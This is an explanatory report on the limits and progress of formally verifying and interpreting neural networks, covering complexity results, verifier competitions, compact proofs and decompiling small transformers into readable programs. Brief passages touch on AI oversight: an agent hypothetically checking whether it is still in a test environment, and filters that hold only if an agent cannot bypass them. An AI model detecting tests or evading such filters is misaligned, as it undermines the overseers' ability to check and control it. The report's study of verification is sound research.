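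If the circuit only has to match the network on a particular input, the question is NP-complete. If it has to match on every input, the question is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which most computer scientists believe to be harder still. A proposed solution to an NP question is easy to check. In the second case, checking a proposed circuit means proving that it agrees with the network on every input, and that proof may itself be very long. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, under the standard definitions of "close". *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, had already reported that basic searches for circuits are infeasible even approximately.

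There is a similar obstacle to explanations in terms of inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers the smallest set of input values that fixes a network's decision. Finding this set is easy for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but the corresponding question for networks with several layers is again $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer.

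Simple search methods can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a network combines three signals, $x_2$, $x_1$ and a second copy of $x_1$, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel out, so the output always equals $x_2$. Removing just one copy changes the output, so a method that tests one part at a time keeps all three signals. Removing both copies at once leaves a circuit with a single part. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a longer version of this example to distinguish four meanings of "minimal".

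It is easy to reach the weaker goal of finding a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one necessary neuron, though most of the others may be superfluous. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so if a program goes down a list of the neurons in any order and removes them one by one, at some point removing a single neuron breaks the behaviour. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit. The program can find such a point by testing the middle of the list, then the middle of a half that must contain a break, and so on, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

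Circuits that look right on a dataset often fail elsewhere. Adolfi and colleagues think their results help explain this, but a simpler explanation is that researchers tested the circuits only on that dataset. Hadad and colleagues address the limited testing by running a copy of the circuit alongside the full network on the same input and using a verification tool to prove that the two outputs stay close for every image in a small region. In their experiments on vision models, even tiny changes to an image made the outputs diverge for circuits that ordinary methods had found by testing samples. Their own circuits came with a proof, but it covered only the small regions around chosen images.

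An auditor rarely needs the smallest circuit, so the hardness of finding it does not directly hinder certification. It is a bigger problem for anyone hoping that an automatic tool will always find a short explanation if one exists.

### Rice's theorem and the size of the input

Some people cite a theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice as proof that nobody can verify an AI system. The theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

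A procedure that could always predict whether a program will print a forbidden word would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer that question. Given any program P that prints nothing, one can build a new program that runs P and then prints the forbidden word. The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so predicting whether the word appears would also predict whether P stops.

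The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people may still find a proof about a particular program, such as one trained model. A model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input is also much simpler than programs in general. It always finishes after a fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all.

Testing every prompt is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ of them.

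Undecidability can return when a model works as an agent that writes notes to a file and reads them later. If the file can grow without limit, the model can act as a Turing machine's rule table, with the file as its tape. No general method can then determine whether such agents will ever send a particular email. Real storage is finite, so the agent has finitely many states, but a one-gigabyte file alone has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents.

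Omohundro's reply to arguments from the halting problem is the same as the reply to Dickson, that people can design the system to be verifiable. Developers could stop the agent after a fixed number of steps, or pass each of its actions through a filter. With a filter, a proof like the one about 7391 works whatever the agent writes in its notes, as long as the agent can't bypass the filter.

### Short code that has to be run

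Even if somebody translated a model into a page of clear code, people might have to run it to learn what it does, as with the Busy Beaver machines. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to carry out every step. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is rule 30, the eight-bit rule whose results Finzi and colleagues' models could not distinguish from random data.

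*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, argues that advanced AI agents will probably be irreducible too. It compares an agent in a complicated environment to an ecosystem, which is hard to predict because it has many interacting parts and keeps producing new situations. The most efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour would then be to run it in exactly that environment, and studying its circuits in detail would add little. Rough models could still give reliable predictions, but only a few. As a warning, the post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, which it describes as a failure.

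The post relies on an analogy with living systems and does not prove that any trained model is irreducible. The analogy with the brain is also imperfect, because researchers can read every weight of a model and repeat an experiment on it as often as they like. According to the post, this advantage will probably speed up the work only moderately.

More importantly, a specification usually requires much less than predicting exactly what will happen. One commenter on the post pointed out that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, an auditor might find that an agent is checking whether it is still in a test environment, even if the auditor doesn't know what the agent will do next.

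Some exact facts about Rule 30 can be proved without simulating it. On an endless row of zeros with a single 1, every step adds a 1 at each end of the pattern, so after a million steps the pattern is exactly 2,000,001 cells wide. The proof takes one line. There may be no such shortcut for finding the values of the cells near the middle. A certificate for an irreducible system is therefore possible if the specification concerns a property like the width, but may be infeasible if it depends on details like the middle cells.

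### What can verification tools prove about trained networks?

The results about NP, coNP and circuits concern the worst case. They show that hard networks exist, but people built those networks to be hard, and training may produce easier ones. Some theorists conjecture that regularities in real networks always have reasonably short explanations. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

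Katz and colleagues' own experiments show that checking a network can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. They tested 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Fixing this choice for every unit makes the network a linear calculation that is easy to check, but there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues' tool avoided most of them because many units were irrelevant to the question. It proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

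Most of today's best tools work by calculating bounds. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1 and a network outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x). The output is always 0, but a tool that bounds each term separately can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. Better tools track how each unit depends on the input, which gives tighter bounds. If these are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again. Every split can double the work, so the exponential growth returns on hard problems.

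Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 edition of an annual competition for such tools. Researchers, including some of the competing teams, proposed the problems, and the competitors voted on which of them to put in the main part. The problems included these:

| Trained network | Weights | What the tool has to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The check is valid in every state, with 2 to 6 variables |
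| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a range of 5 sensor readings |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a given image never alter its label |
| Image classifiers for 100 or 200 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to a given image never alter its label |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of a given image never alter its label |

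The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Only 18 of the problems involved VGG-16, the largest network, so the total gives little information about it. The vision transformers belong to the same family of networks as language models, but their designers made them unusually small so that the tools would have a chance of settling the problems. They have two or three layers and label only about 60% of images correctly.

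The largest networks in the 2025 competition were no larger than those of the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists tools that attempted the same VGG-16 problems, which date from 2022. Both reports call the verification of neural networks an open problem. A model with a trillion parameters has about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

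Size is only part of the gap, because most of the problems with large networks concern a single image and small changes to it. A proof that a photograph of a cat keeps its label after tiny changes does not apply to a different photograph. The simple controllers come closest to a guarantee for all circumstances, because the property has to hold in every state, but their networks are among the smallest in the competition.

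Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One set of problems uses image classifiers trained this way. For each of 10,000 test images, a tool tried to prove that no small change would alter the label. The narrower of two networks labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and the tool proved that 66.0% were both correct and stable. The wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%, and the tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14% of the images. When the networks had to withstand changes four times as large, their accuracy was only about 57%.

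Many of the tools' results are not yet certificates. A tool must show any counterexample it finds, but when it claims a proof, it usually reports only that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs are needed because verification tools have bugs. One tool settled 2,637 problems but also gave 94 answers that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results, so a proof can be wrong about the network that actually runs if an output lies very close to the limit.

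The tools are likely to keep improving, partly because AI can help write them. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to build a new verifier in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

The difficulty of a proof depends on how a network computes its outputs, as well as on which outputs it computes. Another set of problems in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that takes a network and a property and produces a second network that computes exactly the same function. The property is harder to verify for the second network because Relusplitter has replaced units whose state was easy to predict with units that require the tool to consider more cases. Making the opposite replacement could make a proof easier.

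## Does understanding a model shorten the proof about it?

Most verification tools use a network's weights and architecture but no account of what the network has learned. Someone who has worked out the learned algorithm might be able to prove more with less calculation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first measured this effect directly in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They looked for short proofs that a model answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly, and chose a task small enough to check each proof against a test of every input.

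### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, from different random starting points, to output the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with a single layer and about 8,300 weights. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. They trained each model on 384,000 random sequences, at most 2.3% of all inputs, and the average accuracy over every input was 99.92%.

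The layer works by attention. It gives each of the four numbers a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes what it reads from the four positions in those proportions. By examining one model closely and then measuring the others, the researchers found that all 151 use the same algorithm:

1. **Attend to larger numbers.** Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by $e^{1.24}$, or about 3.4.
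2. **Copy.** The model raises the output score of whichever number it attends to.

If the input is 5, 12, 37 and 40, the 40 gets about 41 times as much weight as the 37, and the model outputs 40. If the input is 39, 39, 39 and 40, the 40 gets only a little over half of the total weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this affects the answer only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

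### How the explanation removes cases

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation, applied to the weights of any model of this design, never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy. A computer then runs the calculation on one particular model. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

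They leave out the general argument on the grounds that any reasonable one is much shorter than the list of the model's weights. That is plausible for a large model, but here the argument fills more than twenty pages and the model has only 8,300 weights. Some steps for the shortest proofs are only sketched, and the argument assumes exact arithmetic, so a machine could not yet check these proofs from start to finish.

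The simplest proof is brute force, which runs the model on every sequence. The researchers estimate that this takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion. That looks high, since a model of this size should need fewer than 100,000 operations per sequence, or about $2^{40}$ in total. Even with the lower estimate, the other proofs would be thousands of times shorter than brute force.

The *cubic* proof relies on the fact that attention mixes its inputs. In the sequence 40, 12, 5, 20, the 12 and the 5 might pull the output away from 40, but a mixture of the two can't pull it further than the worse one would alone. If the model is right on the related sequences that contain 40, 20 and only one of the other two numbers, it must be right on this sequence too. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most $64^3$ of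 these, or 262,144, which gives the proof its name. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, or 34 million, and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%.

The *sub-cubic* proofs also use the rule about size. Numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, so the calculation can replace them all with the most harmful one instead of trying each one. A table lists how far below the largest number the others must be for this to work, usually 1 to 5. The proofs count sequences with a closer runner-up as failures, and these make up about 7% of all sequences in the model examined most closely. The obvious way to compute the table takes longer than brute force, but this does not lengthen the proof, because a checker only has to read the table and confirm that it works.

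The calculation also loses accuracy when it bounds two parts of the model separately. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when the largest number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. The two always cancel, but adding the worst case of each part gives −20, which would require the largest number to be odd and even at once. Moving the average effect of the largest number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases is enough to raise the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

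Other sub-cubic proofs simplify parts of the model. The attention scores form a 64 by 64 matrix, but one pattern, in which the score depends on the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can use that pattern and bound the rest. The same method works for the direct path, by which the last number slightly affects the output without passing through attention. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

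| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Attention scores simplified | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with a crude limit on the rest | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% | $2^{12}$ |
| Direct path simplified | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% | $2^{13}$ |
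| The same, with a crude limit on the rest | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% | $2^{13}$ |

The last proof covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are presumably among the 64 sequences in which all four numbers are the same.

### What remains unexplained

The *unexplained dimensions* of a proof are the numbers someone would still have to look up to know exactly what the model does, assuming the explanation behind the proof is right. A brute-force proof uses no explanation, so it treats the whole model as a table with 64 output scores for each of the $64^4$ sequences, about a billion entries. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 entries, and the shortest proofs leave about 4,000.

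The copying step is a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, or 4,096 entries, that records how attending to each number affects the score of each possible answer. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check this step without calculating the whole table, although a single word, "copying", explains it. Understanding the model therefore reduced a billion unexplained numbers to a few thousand, which is still about half the number of weights in the model.

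Across the 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. This correlation is weak evidence that understanding shortens proofs, because both quantities largely count the table entries a calculation must go through. A better test compares proofs of the same length. When a proof keeps only the main pattern in the attention scores, it certifies higher accuracy for models whose scores follow that pattern more closely. In the type of proof where this trend is clearest, closeness of fit accounts for about 41% of the variation in certified accuracy.

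Across all the strategies, however, more understanding goes with lower certified accuracy. The shortest proofs use the most understanding, but they also discard the most detail. A faithful explanation recovers part of what a short proof loses, but in this experiment it never recovered everything.

The best evidence that understanding helps comes from longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Brute force for 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in less than two minutes. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, but the cubic proof grows only with the square of that length. Networks with no short proofs may well exist, as the results about NP and coNP suggest, but these trained networks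 do have short proofs.

### Small errors that add up

The shortest proofs certify so little because they have to allow for the worst combination of many small errors. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors, each +0.001 or −0.001. If the signs are independent, the total is usually around 0.1, because random errors mostly cancel and their typical sum grows only with the square root of their number. If nothing is known about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10.

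Gross and colleagues measured this problem in one of their models. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix and asked how much the remainders, multiplied together, could change the difference between two scores. The true answer is 1.85. For comparison, increasing a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 in these units (the model later divides scores by $\sqrt{32}$, which gives the 1.24 above). The remainders are therefore almost harmless. But multiplying the matrices out takes time that a short proof is meant to save, and quicker methods give looser limits:

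| How to limit the remainder | Limit | Equivalent change in the input number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best shortcut found | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Find the most that the whole product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply | 43 | 6 |
| Go through the weights once, row by row | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

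With a limit of 97, a proof cannot rule out that the model attends more to a 27 than to a 40. Proofs that use this method for the attention scores still certify about 32% accuracy, because in many sequences the largest number is much larger than the others. A limit of 2,732 is useless because it is equivalent to changing a number by 390, and the numbers only go up to 63.

The remainders are not entirely random, although they look like noise. Replacing them with random numbers of similar size gave a largest difference of about 1.31, well below the real 1.85. The real remainders also tend to be bigger for larger numbers. Some of the remainder may therefore have an explanation that nobody has found yet.

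Such errors have more chances to multiply in a deeper model. The best shortcut overstates the remainder by a factor of three in one part of a single layer. If the error tripled at each of 100 layers, the final limit would be about $10^{47}$ times too high. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why random errors fail to build up across layers. If so, a person could understand everything important about a model and still be unable to turn that understanding into a short proof. One alternative might be to reason about what errors typically do instead of proving worst-case limits. The Alignment Research Center, which supported the experiment, is looking for mathematical explanations that could be used to verify networks, according to its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

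### An explanation that failed the test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used short proofs to judge between competing explanations of networks that had learned to combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single one. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single equivalent, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

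Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Each group of neurons uses a set of vectors, and each rearrangement only swaps vectors within that set. With four objects, for example, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners trade places.

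Their proof has three steps.

1. Build an ideal version of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the ideal network scores the right answer above every other. Because of the symmetry, this margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs, so running the ideal network once is enough.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. Wherever this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right.

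This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and the advantage grows with the number of rearrangements. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For most of the others, the proof certified nothing, so the average certified accuracy was only 50.4%.

After these failures, the researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the expected pairs of vectors. The average certified accuracy for the other 55 was 91.7%. Without the failed proofs, the researchers might have kept believing that their explanation applied to every network.

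Proofs based on one of the earlier explanations, which groups the rearrangements into classes called cosets, gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy for every network. Its proponents had supported it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results still supported it. A proof is a stricter test, but a poor bound does not refute an explanation, because whoever wrote the proof may have used looser estimates than necessary.

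A false explanation can lower the accuracy that the checking program certifies, but it can never raise it above the true accuracy. An auditor could therefore accept explanations from an AI system with unknown aims, as Omohundro proposed for designs that come with proofs.

### Adding on a clock

The models in Gross and colleagues' experiment had no MLP layers, which contain a large share of a language model's weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in a model trained to add on a 59-hour clock, where 30 + 40 = 11. Earlier researchers had tried every input to find out what went into the layer and what came out, but they had not explained how its 512 neurons produced the result.

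Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here, a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k is a frequency (a multiple of $2\pi/59$). The right-hand side is highest when c equals a + b on the clock, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The model repeats this for a few frequencies and adds the results.

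With this explanation, researchers can prove a limit on the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights, without trying every input. For the model they studied most closely, the proven limit on the difference between the rectangles and the integral was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%. The gap exists partly because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave spaces in others, and these errors partly cancel. Nobody has found a quick way to calculate how much they cancel.

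The result also covers less than the other two experiments, because it proves a limit on the error in one layer's output, not on how often the model answers incorrectly. Of 151 models, 100 had neurons that matched the explanation's basic structure at every frequency. In 82% of the cases from those models, the actual errors were below 10%, and the median proven limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

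### Could the method work for larger models?

The largest open problem is superposition, in which a model uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Jason Gross explained why superposition makes proofs hard in episode 40 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, but proving this for a particular set means comparing every pair. A million features would need about 500 billion comparisons. Faster methods would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the directions follow a system that makes their overlaps easy to limit. Gross had still found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and he suggested rearranging networks so that what works on average also works systematically.

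A related idea is to train the network a little further until it fits its explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list a forthcoming paper on this approach by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross. If the fit were perfect, there would be no remainder to limit. But the network could lose some ability, as image classifiers trained to be easy to verify do, since some of the remainder may contribute to its performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate short proofs highly as a way to evaluate explanations, but add that nobody knows how to get informative results for much larger models with superposition.

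Automatic tools may help with part of the problem. Ordinary network verifiers also tend to produce extremely large proofs, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms to shrink them. But a model with a trillion weights is about 120 million times as large as the models that find the largest of four numbers. Even a proof no longer than the list of weights would be far too long for people to read, although a computer could check it.

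### From accuracy to alignment

The models differ in more than size. The rule "output the largest number" is exact and takes one line, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of aligned behaviour. The algorithm for finding the largest number is also unusually simple, while memorised facts such as birth dates have no pattern that would let a proof check them in groups.

Gross and colleagues also certified average accuracy over all sequences, each counted equally. A bound of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 sequences without a guarantee, and an attacker could pick every input from those. Even better proofs could not guarantee every sequence, because a typical model gets about 13,000 of them wrong.

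Their method, however, provides more than an average, because it sorts the sequences into groups and proves that the model is right on every member of certain groups. A filter could refuse all other sequences, and the remaining answers would all be correct, apart from possible rounding errors. The filter would be pointless for this task, since a one-line program finds the largest number without mistakes, but it would be valuable for tasks where people can define a right answer exactly but cannot write a program that finds it.

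## Which models have been turned into readable programs?

For the short proofs about small networks, people first had to work out each network's algorithm by hand. Other researchers have built tools that turn a network's weights into a readable program. They have applied these tools to models ranging from networks built from code to small language models, and the explanations cover less of a model's behavior as the models become more realistic.

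### Networks made from code

Interpretability tools are easiest to test on a model whose program is already known. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer, such as attention and MLP layers. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, so researchers can test whether a tool recovers the program.

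Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled a large number of programs into transformer weights and trained another network to translate the weights back into code. This decompiler reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly. More than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original, even if the code differed.

The decompiler was roughly a thousand times as large as the networks it translated. The compiler that produced those networks arranges their weights in clean patterns without superposition, whereas a trained network's weights look almost random. According to *Tracr*, nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

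### From recurrent networks to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark (2024), applied a method called MIPS to trained networks as a small first test of the plan to replace networks with verified code. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and store information from earlier items in a set of numbers called the hidden state. The 62 tasks included adding two binary numbers and summing the last five numbers. The researchers left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

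MIPS has four steps.

1. **Train a small network.** The software looks for the smallest network that gets every test answer right.
2. **Tidy the weights.** The software converts the network to a simpler one that computes the same function, and rounds weights that are very close to whole numbers.
3. **Find the separate states.** The software records the hidden state on many inputs and looks for tight clusters or a regular grid, which it labels with bits or whole numbers.
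4. **Write the rules.** The network is now a table that gives the next state and the output in each case. The software searches for the simplest formulas that fit the table and puts them into a Python template.

In the network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The program MIPS wrote works one column at a time, adding the two digits and the carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two are. This is ordinary column addition, which the network had learned from examples alone. With some manual work, Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program adds any binary numbers correctly.

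MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of the 62 tasks. The tidying step affected how readable the code was, and sometimes whether MIPS succeeded at all. Without this step, the program for the sum of the last five numbers kept five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updated one of them with the formula b − c − d − e + x + 480. With tidying, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up. The two programs are about equally long, but only the tidied one is easy to understand.

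Many of the 30 failures were on tasks with very short programs, such as finding the largest number so far. One common cause was noise in the hidden states, which put a few wrong entries into the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS could not handle. Even when a task has a short program, a tool may therefore fail to extract one from a network that performs the task.

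In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a transformer they designed for the purpose. Training gradually pushes this "Discrete Transformer" towards all-or-nothing choices, from which software can then extract rules. It performed about as well as MIPS on the discrete tasks both were tested on, and it also worked on tasks with continuous intermediate values. But because the transformer was specially designed, these results don't show whether an ordinary one contains a readable program.

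### Rewriting an ordinary transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the standard way, with the same basic design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their method translates the whole model into a program and then shortens the program.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, and every layer adds to those numbers. Layer normalisation prevents us from tracing each number back to its sources, because it divides the list by a measure of how much its numbers vary, so the effect of each number depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that dividing by a fixed constant instead would barely change the model's outputs. Other researchers had already fine-tuned language models to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

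If the replacement changes nothing at all, Huang and colleagues prove that a program in D-RASP, their version of RASP, gives exactly the same outputs as the model. The program starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. It then uses four kinds of instruction:

- *select* scores how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one
- *aggregate* uses these scores to calculate a weighted average of a variable
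- *element-wise operations* apply a function at each position separately, as MLP layers do
- *project* turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

The program has a separate variable for each route information can take through the model. A model with one layer and one attention head needs 13 lines. Each further layer can combine all the variables from the layers before it, so the program grows exponentially with depth. With four heads per layer, a one-layer model becomes 56 lines and a four-layer model becomes 16,201,616. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers of 96 heads, the same formula gives about $10^{437}$ lines. An exact translation into simple instructions can therefore be far longer than the model's list of weights.

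To shorten the program, the software puts an adjustable gate on each connection in the model. Closing a gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant. A training procedure closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original. It starts with whole components and then moves on to individual routes, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. Finally, the software tries to replace each remaining matrix or function with a *primitive*, a simple operation from a prepared library, such as "attend to positions with the same symbol".

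Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it agrees with the model on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The program agrees on an input only if its predictions match the model's at every position where the model must answer. This standard is looser than the 100% test accuracy that MIPS required, and it gives no worst-case guarantee.

### A program in three lines

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to the same three lines, shown here without the special treatment of markers:

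```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "banana", with a marker at each end. The empty brackets in line 1 mean that the program averages over all eight positions with equal weight. Bakalova (2026) explains in a blog post of the same title that the variable *a1* then holds the relative frequency of each symbol. In this example, the frequencies are 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", and 1/8 for "b" and for each marker. Line 2 turns each letter's frequency into a score for that letter and ignores the markers. Line 3 converts the scores into probabilities, and "a" gets the highest one.

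This program agreed with the one-layer model on 99% of inputs and gave the right answer on nearly all of them. The model was wrong on 1.6% of strings with 101 to 150 letters, so at least some of the disagreements are probably cases where the model is wrong and the program is right.

Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the string. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share is the amount one symbol contributes in a string of that length. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share. It allows the string to end only when the shares of opening and closing brackets are equal.

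The table gives results for some of the models. The final column shows how often each program agreed with its model after the software tried to substitute primitives.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Lines | Agreement after pruning | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 1 | 4 | 3 | 98% | 99% |
| Brackets up to 4 deep | 1 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Brackets up to 12 deep | 4 | 2 | 14 | 92% | 99% |
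| Sort a list of numbers | 1 | 1 | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Copy a list in reverse | 4 | 1 | 9 | 97% | 98% |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 4 | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| Count from one number to another | 2 | 4 | 11 | 94% | 86% |

The lowest final agreement was 80%, for a model that had to find the most common digit in each of three interleaved strings. This program and the one with 86% agreement met the 90% threshold after pruning but fell below it once the software substituted primitives. All the models are tiny, ranging from a few thousand weights to about 3 million, judging by their dimensions.

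### What the line count leaves out

The sorting program has only five lines, but two of them refer to large objects. Line 1 uses a learned table of over 22,000 scores, with more than 150 rows and 150 columns. The table makes the program attend mostly to numbers slightly larger than the current one. Line 3 calls a function that is still a small neural network, because no primitive matched it well enough. Huang and colleagues inferred what this function does from sample inputs and outputs. It appears to pick out the symbol with the largest share.

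Across the published programs, the software found primitives for 34% of the select instructions, 30% of the project instructions and 19% of the MLP operations. The rest were left as tables of numbers. People can often see the pattern in a table from a picture of it, but a full description of the program would have to include the numbers. The three-line program for the most frequent letter is complete without any such tables.

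### Which models resisted?

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a transformer will generalise to inputs longer than those in its training data if a short RASP program can perform the task. Huang and colleagues therefore expected to find short programs only in models that generalised this way.

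The results mostly fit this expectation. Some models generalised to longer inputs on 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method extracted programs for all eight. No model generalised on the other three, and the method failed on them. The researchers also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Models generalised on 14 of these, and the method worked for 9 of those. It failed for the three languages on which models did not generalise.

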